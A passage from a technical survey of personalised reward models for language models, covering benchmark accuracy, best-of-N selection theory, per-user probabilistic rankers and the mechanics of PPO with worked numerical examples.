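| Personalized RM | Thousands of pairs; new users need retraining | Yes | Scores |
| VPL | A few conversations, or 50 or more pairs | Yes | Scores |
| FaRM | 50 to 64 questions; 16 sufficed on one dataset | No | Scores |
| Meta-learned weights | About three conversations, or 50 pairs | Yes | Scores |
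| SynthesizeMe | About 5 to 15 pairs | Not for the user's own prompt | Comparisons |

### Accuracy on simulated and real choices

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Two had simulated users who often disagreed, and the third contained five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Personalized RM was the most accurate on all three, beating the second-best method, separate reward models, by up to 6%. Where users disagreed strongly, the methods differed by up to 36%.

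On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods, including an ordinary reward model, performed about equally well. The majority's choice already matched each annotator's own 81 to 87% of the time, so personalisation could add little. A perfect score is also unrealistic with real people, because they don't always choose consistently. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9.

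The best method on average was not the best for every user. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary reward model failed to learn this user's preferences, a separate model learned them well, and Personalized RM learned them only partly. For new users, GPO needed only 30 to 300 pairs to come close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000.

Gains are much smaller when the users are real and have supplied little data. Cai and colleagues tested their method and several others on PRISM and on the Reddit summaries. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, with 50% expected from guessing.

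| Judge | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, same for everyone | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted judge | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned reward model | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Meta-learned weights, older base model | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Meta-learned weights, newer base model | 65.3 | 69.6 |

Most of the other methods used the older base model, so in the fairest comparison meta-learning gained only 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on the summaries. The same version was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. That figure is probably partly noise, since with only about three test conversations per user, it would do badly on a few users by chance.

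Ryan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested SynthesizeMe with a 70-billion-parameter model. It raised a prompted judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. A reward model fine-tuned on thousands of other choices from the same datasets reached 71.5% and 63.5% with no information about the individual user. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to its training raised these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, gains within the margin of error. The test was particularly hard for prompted judges because the researchers had kept only pairs on which five such judges tended to disagree. Even so, a personalised judge that beats an untrained one may have learned little about the individual, so it also needs to beat an unpersonalised judge trained on similar data.

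### Losses on safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning a reward model on one user's choices can make it worse at what it learned before. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately on individual users' choices. They then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets, but hardly changed after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agreed.

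The experiment measured judges but did not train any policies, so it doesn't show that personalised responses become unsafe. However, a policy trained against such a judge would get weaker signals to avoid unsafe or badly reasoned answers. The result also applies to only one design. FaRM avoids forgetting because it leaves its underlying language model unchanged, but its score reflects safety only if one of the 20 qualities covers it. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters responses, but they did not test this.

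### A benchmark for personal taste

A judge can often predict a user's choice just by picking the generally better response. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut in *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark of 2,830 questions. Each question has a rubric listing what the person who asked it wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. The judge sees the question and both responses, but not the rubric, and has to identify the response that followed it.

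The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash itself, whose highest score was 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. When given the rubrics, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject. The hard part is therefore working out what the user wants, since checking a response against a given rubric is easy.

Even 76% probably overstates how much the judges inferred about individual taste, since they had no information about the users. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to the overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. The way they built the pairs may also have raised the scores. Annotators rated the rejected responses about 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished the two with up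 to 65% accuracy.

When Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's earlier posts to the prompt, general reward models became less accurate. These models had trained on prompts and responses alone, and old posts show only indirectly what someone wants from a new answer. The researchers then trained another model to predict a rubric from the posts. With this rubric in the prompt, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. Training reward models with user profiles gave mixed results. Profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model built on a smaller one.

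### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

Ma and colleagues also tested whether more accurate judges lead to better responses. They used six general reward models, none of which was given a user profile, and a small policy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For best-of-N, each reward model picked one of 16 candidates. For PPO, the researchers trained a policy against each reward model and took a single response per question. A larger language model then graded the responses against the users' rubrics.

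The table shows averages over the three subject areas. The untrained policy, without selection, scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
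| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model came first in both the best-of-16 and PPO tests, but the least accurate, which barely beat guessing, came second in both. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

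Ma and colleagues nevertheless call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, pointing out that it predicted the results better than two earlier test sets did, especially on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking. Those measures depend heavily on InternLM2 7B coming first each time. The narrow confidence intervals they report describe each reward model's accuracy, not the correlation across six models. The relationship may be weak because the benchmark's pairs came from a strong model and were designed to differ, while the judges in the later tests had to choose between a small model's own attempts.

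Selection improved on the untrained policy with all six reward models. PPO produced larger gains with two of them but made the policy worse with two others. Ma and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which limits drift. The scores also varied widely between subjects. With Skywork 8B, PPO reached 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.04 and 0.02 on the other two subjects. A single PPO result is therefore weak evidence about a judge's quality.

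### Agreement between judges and people

Published rates of agreement between language-model judges and people range from poor to nearly perfect. Much of the difference depends on whether the people were the users themselves or outsiders who had read a description of the users.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave each judge a description of a person, asked which of two responses that person had preferred, and compared the judge's choice with the person's own recorded answer. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets. Of these, it scored 94.6% on one where one response openly reflected the description, but only 63.5% on opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to news articles.

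The study also found a limit that the better models released since GPT-4 may not remove. On 300 of the survey questions, groups of three crowd workers read the same descriptions and voted. They were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, which suggests that the descriptions didn't contain enough information. GPT-4 could to some extent recognise when they did. On PRISM, it was right in 91% of the cases where it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, although these were only about an eighth of all cases. These figures also depend on how hard the pairs are. When Ryan and colleagues later used the same prompt on their selection of contested PRISM pairs, accuracy was only 54 to 55%.

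Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, also found low agreement, but between judges and outsiders. Three hired annotators compared generic responses with ones that five recent models had personalised for users of a public chatbot dataset. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with them, and the best prompted judge reached about 0.37. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325, so the judges had no consistent standard to match. Because the users never rated the responses, the study is better evidence that outsiders disagree about good personalisation than that judges misread users.

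It also found that several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with a remark about their interest in machine learning. The human annotators showed almost no preference for this. Of the five models, those that mentioned such facts most often in their own responses also tended to show the strongest bias as judges. A policy trained against a judge with this bias could learn to mention the user's interests without making its answers more useful.

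The most favourable results come from studies in which the judge and the human annotators worked from the same description. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports that its judge agreed with the human majority in 90.14% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students, who read a user's profile and picked the more personalised and useful of two responses. Some responses came from models before fine-tuning and others from models after it, so differences in general quality may have made many choices easy. Ma and colleagues' 97.5% agreement is a similar kind of result, because their evaluator and annotators both checked responses against a written rubric. These figures show that a language model can apply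 a description much as a human reader would, but not whether the description was right about the user.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a personal judge's task. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Given one to eight of an annotator's past decisions, a language model then predicted that person's verdicts on new pairs. The best set-ups were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge with no information about the annotator.

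The biggest gains came from including the annotator's spoken explanation of each decision in the examples, which directly helps with the attribution problem. Logs of how annotators moved through the interface took less effort to collect than these explanations, but often made the predictions worse. The method also worked less well for annotators whose verdicts departed from the consensus, the people an average judge suits least.

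## Best-of-N sampling: choosing without training

The simplest use of a judge is to let it pick the response. Best-of-N sampling has three steps:

1. The policy writes N candidates for the user's prompt, each independently of the others.
2. The judge scores every candidate.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.

With best-of-N sampling, all users can share one policy, and only the judge that scores its outputs has to be personalised. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) point out that the developer only has to update the judge when preferences change, and that the method works even when the model's weights are unavailable, because it needs only the model's text output. Their own variant also favours candidates that resemble the rest of the sample.

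Best-of-N uses only the judge's top-ranked answer, so the scale of the scores and mistakes in the order below first place don't affect the choice. A judge that only compares pairs can pick the winner through a knockout tournament. Because only first place matters, accuracy on preference pairs is an imperfect guide to how well a judge selects. A judge could separate poor answers from mediocre ones without error, do well on a test of random pairs, and still confuse the two best candidates.

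### The odds of getting the best answer

In the civil engineering example with N = 4, the user gets answer A unless all four draws miss it. That happens with probability 0.75⁴, or 0.32, so the chance of A is 0.68. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. The probability that best-of-N returns a response y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

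where F(y) is the policy's total probability of responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is its total probability of responses that score strictly lower. For answer B this is 0.75⁴ − 0.5⁴, or 0.25. The table applies the rule to different values of N.

| N | Chance of A | Average score | KL divergence from the policy | Upper bound on the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
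| 2 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.84 |

Selection, like training, changes the probabilities of the answers the user receives, so it has a KL divergence from the original policy. The last column is the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes from percentile ranks. A random response is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the judge's ranking, while the best of N falls at percentile u with density N·u^(N−1). The divergence between those two distributions is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Converting percentiles back to responses can lose information, since in the example every percentile above 0.75 leads to the same answer, A. This can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for the responses themselves. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language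 Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a closely related argument to prove the bound even when several responses share a score.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, can be far too high. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that N draws rarely repeat one, as with most long texts.

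The bound holds whatever scores the judge gives, so with 64 candidates the output can move no further than 3.17. This is because choosing from N draws can make a response, good or bad, at most N times as likely as it was. Beirami and colleagues also prove that, by the judge's scores, a best-of-N response beats a fresh sample from the policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, since the fresh sample has one chance in N + 1 of being the best. That limit is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64.

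### Why the gains slow down

The first few extra candidates help most. Mroueh proves that the average score can rise by at most

√( 2σ² · ( log N − (N − 1)/N ) ),

provided that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The four scores in the example have a variance of 0.81, so the limit for N = 4 is 1.02. The actual gain is 0.90.

The square root comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The best of N candidates typically lies near the top 1/N of the distribution. The chance of a score more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). This overstates the average for small samples. On average, the best of 4 normally distributed scores is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above and the best of 64 is 2.34 above. Each fourfold increase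 in candidates adds less than the one before.

These gains are in the judge's score. To find the gain in the user's true taste, Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, assume that a candidate's expected true score rises in a straight line with the judge's score. The average true score is then approximately

μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N),

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the true scores, c is a constant and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. A judge with ρ = 0.5 delivers half the possible gain, and needs about 32 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing from 4. If ρ is zero, extra candidates are wasted, and if it is negative they make the result worse.

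Selection depends on the correlation among candidates for the same prompt. A judge can reach a high overall correlation by scoring responses to easier prompts higher, which doesn't help it choose between candidates. The correlation may also be weaker among the best candidates, where selection happens, than across the whole range.

### Testing the formula on five writing tasks

Zhang and He tested best-of-N on five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two public benchmarks that pair each prompt with what a particular person wrote. The tasks were writing news headlines, academic paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. They used the 30 users with the longest histories for each of the two short tasks (headlines and titles) and the top 20 for each of the others. In the main set-up, the policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, prompted with a few examples of the user's earlier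 writing. It generated up to 30 candidates at a temperature of 1.5 or 1.7, well above the usual range. Even so, 30 samples contained on average only about 25 different headlines or 17 different titles.

Nobody can observe a user's true taste directly, so Zhang and He approximated it by word overlap with the user's own text, averaging ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L. Perfect selection therefore means picking the candidate with the highest overlap. On titles and reviews, its results closely followed the √(ln N) curve, and with 5 to 10 candidates it overtook a policy fine-tuned separately for each user.

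The learned judges did much worse. All of them were reward models built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained to predict the overlap score of a candidate. One used everyone's data pooled together, while others used a single user's. On titles, the pooled model selected no better than chance. On product reviews, the per-user models did worse than the pooled one, even though they had trained on the very person they served. Zhang and He traced these results to two kinds of failure:

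- For some users, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything. They count a user as affected if the correlation for that user is below 0.1. This happened to 25% of product-review users under the per-user models and to none under the pooled model. It was usually more common among users whose candidates all had similar overlap scores, because predicting the average every time is then already quite accurate.
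- For some queries, the scores run against quality, so that the correlation across the candidates is negative. On titles this was true of 46% of queries under the pooled model and 37% under the per-user models.

Zhang and He call the second failure reward hacking, but random scores would correlate negatively with quality on about half of all queries, which is close to the 46% reported. The pooled model had learned almost nothing that helped it choose between titles. On headlines, it did worse than random, as the table below shows.

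Their full formula replaces ρ with an effective correlation,

(1 − α) · [ (1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋| ],

where α is the share of users with near-constant scores, β is the share of queries with a negative correlation, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the other queries and on those negative ones. For the pooled model on titles, α was 0.17, β was 0.46, and the two averages were 0.300 and −0.261. The bracket comes to 0.042 and the whole expression to 0.035, which explains the flat curve.

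Across five tasks and three reward models, the formula's predictions differed from the observed scores by 2.9% on average, using one constant per task taken from the perfect-selection curve. This is good evidence that correlation controls the gain. But a small relative error is easier to achieve when a curve is nearly flat, and measuring the formula's four quantities requires the true scores. The formula is therefore better for explaining why a judge failed than for predicting how well it will perform for a user whose taste is unknown.

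### A judge that learns its own uncertainty

The remedy in Zhang and He is a per-user reward model that predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each candidate's score. For a candidate with true score y, the main part of its training loss is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The correction to the mean is proportional to (μ − y)/σ². If the model misses a score by 0.2, this ratio is 20 when its variance estimate is 0.01 but only 5 when the estimate is 0.04. Examples that the model cannot explain therefore have less influence on its predictions, while the log term keeps it from assigning high variance to every example. A second loss term trains the model to rank the best candidates correctly. The system uses only the mean to select a candidate, and none of several attempts to use the variance as well improved the choice.

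Averaged over the five tasks, the share of users with near-constant scores fell from 15% under the ordinary per-user models to zero, the share of queries with negative correlations from 25% to 6%, and the effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The table shows overlap scores for N = 30, with a prompt containing both examples of the user's writing and a description of their style. The last column is the share of the gap between random and perfect selection that the probabilistic model closed.

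| Task | Random choice | Pooled model | Ordinary per-user model | Probabilistic per-user model | Perfect selection | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.376 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.594 | 71% |
| Titles | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.689 | 60% |
| Abstracts | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.456 | 69% |
| Reddit posts | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.303 | 71% |
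| Product reviews | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 84% |

With only the description in the prompt, the model closed 51% to 76% of the gap, making the range across both set-ups 51% to 84%. In the main set-up, with only the examples, it closed 49% of the gap on headlines and beat the separately fine-tuned policies on three of the five tasks with 5 to 10 candidates.

The selectors ranked in the same order in every set-up, which makes the advantage fairly convincing. Its cause is less clear because the ordinary and probabilistic models also differed in learning rate, number of training passes and early stopping. In a test on headlines, replacing the squared-error loss with the variance-based one raised the overlap score from 0.139 to 0.156, and adding the ordering term raised it further to 0.179. Adding the ordering term to the squared-error loss made no difference.

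The method needs a lot of data. Each reward model trained on 80% of up to 3,000 samples per user for the short tasks and up to 5,000 for the long ones, and every sample had a numerical score. When Zhang and He kept only a tenth of each user's headline data, the result for N = 30 was 0.130, against 0.128 for random choice; with half the data, it was 0.141. A user who has answered a few dozen questions supplies much less data, so the results are weak evidence about such users. A simpler reward model, such as FaRM, can learn from fewer choices, although best-of-N also performed weakly in FaST.

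A general language model would avoid the need for training data, but the two that Zhang and He tried were poor judges of style. The first, a 4-billion-parameter model given a description of the user, picked a headline through a knockout of 29 comparisons and agreed with the overlap scores on 49.9% of pairs. The second, a stronger model, scored candidates one at a time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with overlap. The overlap measure could explain some of this. But the stronger model also did poorly on a test that does not depend on counting shared words, ranking the user's actual headline 12.7th out of 30 on average, where chance would give 15.5th.

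*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses among ten candidates without training by comparing them with the user's past texts. It uses a language model's token probabilities to describe the past texts and each candidate by 41 labels, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor", then returns the candidate whose label distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the user's average. A person can read and check such a profile, but the gains on product reviews were tiny. With Llama 2, ROUGE-L rose from 0.1445 without personalisation to 0.1450. With a smaller model already trained on the task, it rose from 0.1736 for the best retrieval method to 0.1751.

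### General reward models and a small ranker

The per-user models of Zhang and He had a great deal of data about each person. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ask how far a system can get with no data for training on the individual user beyond what is already in the prompt. They used nine datasets in three groups:

- short texts (headlines, paper titles and tweets)
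- long answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society
- explanations of why a product or place suits someone, from Amazon, Yelp and Google

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the user's profile or parts of their history in the prompt, and N went up to 64. The quality measure was ROUGE-L against a reference text for that user.

With perfect selection, results kept improving up to 64 candidates. Ma and colleagues also tested four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were given the same profile as the policy. Even the best of the four at each N stopped improving by N = 16 on short texts and never beat a single sample on long answers. With 64 candidates, it achieved 23% of the possible gain on the Amazon data and less than 12% on each of the other eight datasets. General reward models are trained to recognise good answers, which helps little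 in finding the candidate closest to a particular reference when all the candidates are fluent and relevant.

Their alternative uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally before predicting each token. It joins the final hidden states for the request, the profile and the candidate, each with 3,584 numbers, and passes them through a small neural network with 2.8 million parameters. This ranker trains on 64 candidates per prompt and learns to predict how each one's ROUGE-L compares with the others'. It has no user-specific parameters, so a new user needs only a profile.

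The ranker was the best selector on all nine datasets at N = 64, beating the best general reward model by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L. Enlarging the ranker to 30 million parameters made almost no difference. At that size it achieved 12% to 66% of the possible gain, depending on the dataset, compared with 22% to 70% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on data from the same task. Training on the right task therefore seems to matter much more than size.

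Ma and colleagues also measured how long scoring takes on one graphics card, for one query with 64 candidates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing the candidates, short texts | 0.65 seconds |
| Writing the candidates, long answers | about 11 seconds |
| Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 2.4 seconds on average |
| Scoring with the ranker, if the hidden states are available | 0.0001 seconds |
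| Recomputing the hidden states, if they are not | 0.13 seconds |

The ranker is more than 20,000 times faster than the reward models if the system saves the hidden states while generating the candidates. The researchers' implementation recomputed them, which reduces the advantage to about 18 times, and the reward models also ran on slower software. In either case, generating the candidates takes most of the time, so best-of-N still requires a lot of computation even with a faster ranker. The ranker also needs access to the hidden states, so it loses best-of-N's advantage of working with models that return only text.

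To avoid generating 64 candidates, Ma and colleagues also used the ranker to steer a single response during generation. Whenever the policy's choice of next token was uncertain, they shifted its scores towards tokens that would raise the ranker's prediction. On short texts and long answers, this did about as well as using the ranker to choose from two to four samples, and on recommendations it did slightly worse.

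### Whether selection is the bottleneck

Ma, Zhang and Zhao conclude from these results that the policy can already produce well-personalised responses and that the bottleneck is selection. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test this by splitting the shortfall of a returned response into two parts that add up exactly. The *generation gap* is the difference between the best possible response and the best candidate in the sample. The *selection gap* is the difference between that candidate and the one returned. Suppose the best possible response is A, four draws produce B, C, C and D, and a faulty judge picks C. The generation gap is 1.0 points because the sample did not contain A, and the selection gap is 0.5 because the judge overlooked B.

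More candidates reduce the generation gap but make selection harder, because the leading candidates become more alike. In the model this group analyses, the bound on the generation gap shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which responses vary. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many candidates.

Perfect selection in the experiments means choosing the best candidate in the sample, so the difference between its score and the reward models' scores measures only the selection gap. The generation gap looks larger by the same measure. In the table from Zhang and He, perfect selection scored between 0.30 and 0.69, while the user's own text would score 1.0. On every task, that difference is greater than the difference between random and perfect selection. A user may be happy with a response that shares few words with their own, so these scores are not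 a literal measure of the generation gap. If word overlap is too crude for that, it is also weak evidence about the selection gap.

Researchers disagree about how well word overlap with a reference answer reflects a user's taste. Ma, Zhang and Zhao argue that personal style shows in word choice, which measures of meaning ignore. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, object that ROUGE captures shared content and overlooks style. According to *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), such measures also assume there is only one right answer. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews comparisons with human judgement and finds that they often report no correlation or inconsistent results. The three question-answering datasets take their reference answers from Personalized RewardBench, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote the responses, so overlap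 there apparently measures closeness to that model's wording.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao also graded the selected responses by BLEU, another overlap measure, which counts shared words and phrases. Their ranker still came first on all nine datasets, so it had learned more than how to score well on ROUGE-L. Yet ROUGE-L and BLEU agreed on the best of 64 candidates only 12% to 37% of the time, and their average correlation within a set of candidates was between 0.38 and 0.64, depending on the dataset. These correlations imply that perfect selection by ROUGE-L would deliver only about 40% to 60% of the possible gain in BLEU. If ROUGE-L tracks users' actual preferences no better than it tracks BLEU, about half of the apparent room for improvement comes from chance differences in wording that users would not notice.

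The type of evaluator also affects how well general reward models appear to perform. In the Personalized RewardBench experiments on the same three subjects, choosing responses with any of the six general reward models gave better results than taking a single sample when a language model graded the responses against the user's rubric. Two of those models came from the same families as the ones that failed here. The policy in those experiments was much smaller, so its candidates probably differed more in general quality, but scoring by word overlap may also have contributed to the failure on long answers.

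Another test raises doubts about whether the ranker selects for the individual user. On the recommendation data, Ma, Zhang and Zhao replaced each user's fitted parameters or context with another user's. This changed the overlap score by at most 0.0008 for their ranker and all the other trained judges. The judges had learned which candidates resemble the reference texts for this kind of task, but hardly anything about the individual. The researchers explain that the policy had already personalised the candidates, because it wrote them with the profile in its prompt. That is plausible, but it means that better selection raised the scores without being personal. No users rated the responses, and the researchers leave a human study of style to future work.

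There is also direct evidence that what a model can generate limits what best-of-N can achieve. Wang and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to imitate more than 400 authors, giving them five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write. They assessed the results with classifiers trained to recognise authors, a comparison of stylistic features and a detector of AI-written text. The models came fairly close to people's styles in news and email but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where their writing tended to sound generic. Providing more writing samples helped little. Each model wrote only one response per prompt, with no random variation, so generating more responses might have produced better imitations, and newer models may write better ones.

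If the policy writes in a user's style only once in a million responses, a sample of 64 will contain a response in that style for about one prompt in 15,600. A better judge can't fix this, so serving that user requires changing the prompt or the policy.

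## PPO: training on the size of the reward

PPO uses the judge's scores to change the policy itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, each action is the choice of the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far.

### One training step

1. The policy writes a response y to a training prompt.
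2. The judge scores it, which gives r(y).
3. The developer subtracts a penalty for drift, leaving R = r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). The average penalty over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence.
4. A second model, the *value network* or critic, predicts R from the prompt and the tokens so far. The actual reward minus the prediction is the *advantage*.
5. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits.

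The value network usually starts as a copy of the policy with an output layer that returns a single number (*Learning from the Right Rollouts*, 2026). It learns by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the reward that follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the KL penalty in the reward that the value network predicts. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the penalty in the training objective, so its value networks predict only the score.

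The value network makes a prediction V(s_t) at every token, where s_t is the prompt and the text before token t. Each token has an error

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at that token (usually zero until the last one, apart from any KL penalty) and γ discounts later rewards. The advantage adds up the errors from that token onwards:

Adv_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

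If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the remaining reward minus V(s_t). With a lower λ, the estimate depends more on the value network's predictions.

Suppose the first token of an answer about civil engineering reveals whether it will be short or long. The average score is 0.75 before that token and 1.5 after a short opening, because the two short answers, A and B, score 2.0 and 1.0. If the policy then writes A, the opening has an advantage of 1.25 with λ = 1 but only 0.75 with λ = 0. The next token, which makes the answer funny, has an advantage of 0.5 either way. The value network can therefore separate the credit for brevity from that for humour.

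PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

min( w_t · Adv_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv_t ), where w_t = π_new(token t) / π_old(token t).

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, not the frozen reference model, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good token's probability has risen by 20% or a bad token's has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum lets training correct changes in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of 1.25 falls to half its old probability, the objective is 0.625 instead of the clipped 1.0, so training still pushes the probability back up.

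Clipping matters because PPO uses each batch for several updates. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that 0 was a random policy's score and 1 the best result. PPO scored an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though one task caused the negative average and the networks were far smaller than language models. Clipping applies to each token separately. If 50 tokens each became 20% more likely, the whole response would become about 9,100 times more likely, so the KL penalty is still necessary.

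### The update in the four-answer example

This example treats each answer as a single action and assumes the policy still matches the reference model, so there is no penalty yet. An accurate value network predicts the mean score of 0.75. A gradient step changes each answer's raw score, before the softmax, by the product of the step size (0.5 in the table), the answer's probability and its advantage.

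| Answer | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.290 | 1.16 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.256 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.96 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.85 |

A's raw score rises five times as much as B's, and D's falls five times as much as C's. The odds of A over D rise from 1:1 to 1.37:1. A second update on the same batch would raise A's probability to about 0.34 and lower D's to 0.18. Both probability ratios would then be outside the clipping range, so A and D would contribute no further gradient from this batch.

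C loses probability despite its positive score because that score is below the policy's average. Without subtracting the average, every sample of C would push its probability up. The updates would still point in the right direction on average, but they would be much noisier.

As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the optimum for β = 1, A has a probability of 0.60, a penalty of 0.87 and a remaining reward of 1.13. D is rarer than under the reference model, so its penalty is negative, which raises its remaining reward to 1.13. B and C also have a remaining reward of 1.13, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

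### What score size and bad answers contribute

For the earlier user who scores the four answers 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −5, the advantages are about 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and −5.2. PPO therefore mostly lowers the probability of the formal answer and barely distinguishes the other three, which fits this user's taste.

PPO also learns directly from bad answers. When it samples D, it lowers D's probability, whereas a method that only imitates good answers does so indirectly, by raising the probability of the others. This is useful when a user mainly wants to avoid something, such as a formal tone. Both benefits depend on the judge accurately estimating the distances between answers' scores, but a few dozen choices often show the order of a user's preferences better than their strength.

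### Why PPO is delicate for one user

Thonet and colleagues chose other training methods for FaST partly because the range of FaRM's scores depends on the weights it learns for each user. For the second user, whose scores are three times as large, the advantages are 3.75, 0.75, −0.75 and −3.75. The same gradient step would take A to 0.38 instead of 0.29, which is past the clipping limit. Optimisers that rescale each update by the size of recent gradients reduce this problem, but they don't change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

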